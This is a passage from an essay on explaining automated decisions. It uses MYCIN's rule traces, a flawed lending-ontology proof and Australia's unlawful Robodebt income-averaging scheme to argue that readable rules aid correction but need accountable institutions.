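A reader could also infer reasons from a trace of MYCIN's reasoning that didn't exist. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids just because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. Some conditions were there for convenience. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic, and the age condition kept the program from asking doctors whether a small child was an alcoholic. A reader could easily think that age itself pointed to a particular infection.

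Clancey describes a later program that supplied some of the missing reasons. It explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis using a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. For example, one rule links alcoholism to a particular kind of bacteria. The program explained that alcoholism weakens the patient's defences and lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. MYCIN did not use any of this knowledge to make its diagnosis.

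These explanations were post-hoc, even though MYCIN was not a black box. They were less troubling than a SHAP list because the trace showed how MYCIN reached its diagnosis, and the added text only gave a reason to accept the rule. A doctor could check that reason against medical research. However, keeping the reasons separate from the rules creates a new risk. If someone changes a rule without updating its reason, patients will get a good argument for a rule the program no longer uses.

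Building the reasons into the rules has its own drawbacks. Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, separated medical knowledge from the procedure for using it. Looking back in 1993, he warned that when designers replace a rule of thumb with the exact conditions under which it holds, the program needs more information about each case and may fail to apply the rule where it would have been useful.

Clancey saw no limit to how much detail an explanation could include. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. But in his account, an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug discolours teeth, because they already accept that black teeth are undesirable.

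People can also accept a false explanation. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful rule. Someone contesting a decision needs a true reason, not just a memorable one, and a true reason may not be available. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or gave only slow and tentative answers.

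### Short proofs that are hard to follow

Even an explanation that consists only of familiar words and contains no unnecessary statements can be baffling. Suppose a lender's ontology contains these three statements:

1. A defaulter is anyone whose loans are all in arrears.
2. No defaulter qualifies for a loan.
3. The applicant has no loans.

A reasoner will conclude that the applicant doesn't qualify. In logic, the first statement makes $x$ a defaulter if

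$$\forall y:\ \text{loan}(x,y)\rightarrow\text{arrears}(y),$$

which is true of anyone with no loans, because such a person has no loan that is not in arrears. All three statements are necessary for the conclusion, so they form a supporting axiom set. An applicant who has never borrowed money would thus receive a correct and very short proof that she is a defaulter. She would know that something had gone wrong, but she might not be able to tell which statement to dispute. The fault is in the first one, which should also require at least one loan.

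Ordinary rules are often hard for outsiders as well. Clancey reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them hard to modify. In the Trepan Reloaded study, volunteers looking for an action that would change the outcome were wrong a third of the time, even with the easier trees.

If an explanation includes unnecessary conditions, like the ones Izza and colleagues found in decision-tree paths, an applicant who disproves one has found an error in her file but will still be refused. The lender could leave such conditions out of her letter, add an example of a similar person whom the rule would approve, and keep the full path for auditors.

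### A rule that was easy to trace and unlawful

A program can also apply a simple rule faithfully and still produce an unjustified result. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on her actual earnings in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the figures their employers had given the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had listed, often the whole year.

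Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefit. Averaging gives her the same income in every fortnight:

$$\frac{13\times 2000+13\times 0}{26}=1000.$$

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. With no earnings she was entitled to the full A$500, but with earnings of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$75. The system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and issue a debt of A$5,525. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$6,077.50, even though she owes nothing.

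Nobody would need LIME or SHAP to explain this debt, because the calculation is short enough for the woman to redo herself. A letter that set it out would be faithful and easy to check, and would show her what to dispute. It would fail only the fourth test, because no law justified treating her average income as her actual income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act 1991. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

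In practice, people didn't get such a letter. According to the commission's overview, reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the debt notices gave no explanation, and nobody could understand how the department had calculated the debts. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. A trace would have helped many of them appeal, but it would not have made their debts any more lawful.

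Guizzardi and Guarino's method would have exposed the mistake. The truthmaker for "she earned A$1,000 in this fortnight" is work that earned her A$1,000 in that fortnight, and there was none. Before Robodebt, department staff looked for this kind of evidence, reviewing about 20,000 files a year and asking employers for details when they needed them. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that it reflected her real income. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. Robodebt was designed to operate without these staff, who could notice when the usual rule didn't fit, like doctors who know why children shouldn't take tetracycline.

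But lawyers at the Department of Social Services had already warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A better ontology would have given officials another warning, which they could also have ignored.

### Correcting a rule for everyone

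Written rules still have an advantage over a neural network because they have authors, people can object to a particular rule, and changing that rule corrects every case it affects. Clancey once labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought it would have been more accurate to label them as representations of what three named doctors knew. With that label, a critic would know whom to ask.

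Robodebt's critics could attack averaging directly because it was a definite rule. The Australian Council of Social Service told the responsible minister in a December 2016 letter that averaging was producing wrong results because it ignored people's actual fortnightly earnings. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because they found that averaging alone couldn't prove them. In 2019 the Federal Court declared the same in *Amato*. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

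People who had not appealed also received refunds. If a neural network had estimated each person's fortnightly earnings, appeals could have shown that some estimates were wrong, and a court might have banned the network. But there might have been no single faulty step for a judge to identify and the department to remove while keeping the rest.

The correction took years, however, because the department kept confining the problem to individual cases. When the tribunal cancelled a debt, the department recalculated that person's debt but continued averaging in other cases. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In *Masterton*, an earlier Federal Court case, the department recalculated the debt as nil using other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. A wrong rule also does more harm when it is applied to more people. The first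 version of Robodebt aimed to examine 866,857 possible overpayments, whereas staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

It was also hard to establish who was responsible, even though the arithmetic took seconds to trace. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, using thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses. Its findings came more than a decade after the scheme began. It concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible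 evidence.

### Whether an institution can end the questions

The reasons for a legal rule can end with the decision of a body that has the power to make it, because that decision is what binds people, whereas a medical rule depends on facts that no decision can change. The tetracycline rule, for example, is correct only if the drug harms children's teeth. Someone who asks why Australian benefit law counts earnings by the fortnight can learn that Parliament wanted to support people when they needed it. She may think another period would be fairer, but she would have to argue that with Parliament, because the department and the tribunal have to apply the law as it is.

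An institution that answers for a rule can therefore end a dispute without finding a rule that needs no further explanation. Robodebt shows that the institution must also have the authority to adopt the rule and know how it works. The department had no power to replace the legal definition of income, and Cabinet approved the scheme without being told about averaging. Leonelli's Glassbox proposal has a governance layer in which people approve the model in advance, but their approval provides little protection if they depend on the rule's promoters for information.

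Some people within the institution also have to understand the rule. Guizzardi and Guarino make this point in response to an argument they attribute to Babic and colleagues, that trust in the process behind a system can replace an explanation of it. Passengers can board planes without asking how they work because engineers somewhere understand them. Clancey reached a related conclusion in 1993. He no longer regarded the reasons for a rule as objective proof that it was correct, since people can find reasons for or against any rule as circumstances change. He also wrote that a system is a "glass box" only in relation to the practices of a community.

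Banks' lending rules complicate the matter because they rest partly on the bank's authority and partly on factual claims. A bank can decide, within the law, not to lend to people whose debts exceed 45% of their income. But if it rejects people in new jobs on the grounds that they default more often, it needs evidence, just as a doctor would. Naming the committee that approved the rule shows the applicant who is responsible, but doesn't show that the claim is true. To check that, a regulator would have to ask for the default figures.

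An orderly account of a rule may also discourage such questions. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined the business rules behind Robodebt and concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful whenever journalists, politicians or academics criticised it.

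This is imperfect evidence that readable rules mislead people, because officials had given the Ombudsman a false account of the earlier legal advice and the department had contributed a good deal to his report. Still, his conclusion about accuracy missed the main problem. The system could process the available information perfectly and still produce a false debt, because a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Someone who checks a trace line by line can make the same mistake if each line follows from the one before.

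On balance, the risk seems worth taking. Averaging was simple enough for a welfare organisation and individual tribunal members to work out its flaws, even though the department made this difficult. They would have found it much harder to say why a neural network had got someone's earnings wrong. They had trouble getting the department to act on their findings, which is more a reason for stronger outside supervision than for a different kind of model. The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

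A trace could also make the weak point easier to see by including each rule's legal source, who approved the rule and who has the power to change it. For Robodebt, the line that divided a year's income by 26 would have needed a source in the Social Security Act, which the department's supporters would have had trouble finding. The 2017 legal advice that defended averaging as a last resort cited no legislation or case law to support that view. An official could have entered an irrelevant section number to mislead people, but a tribunal member could have looked it up.
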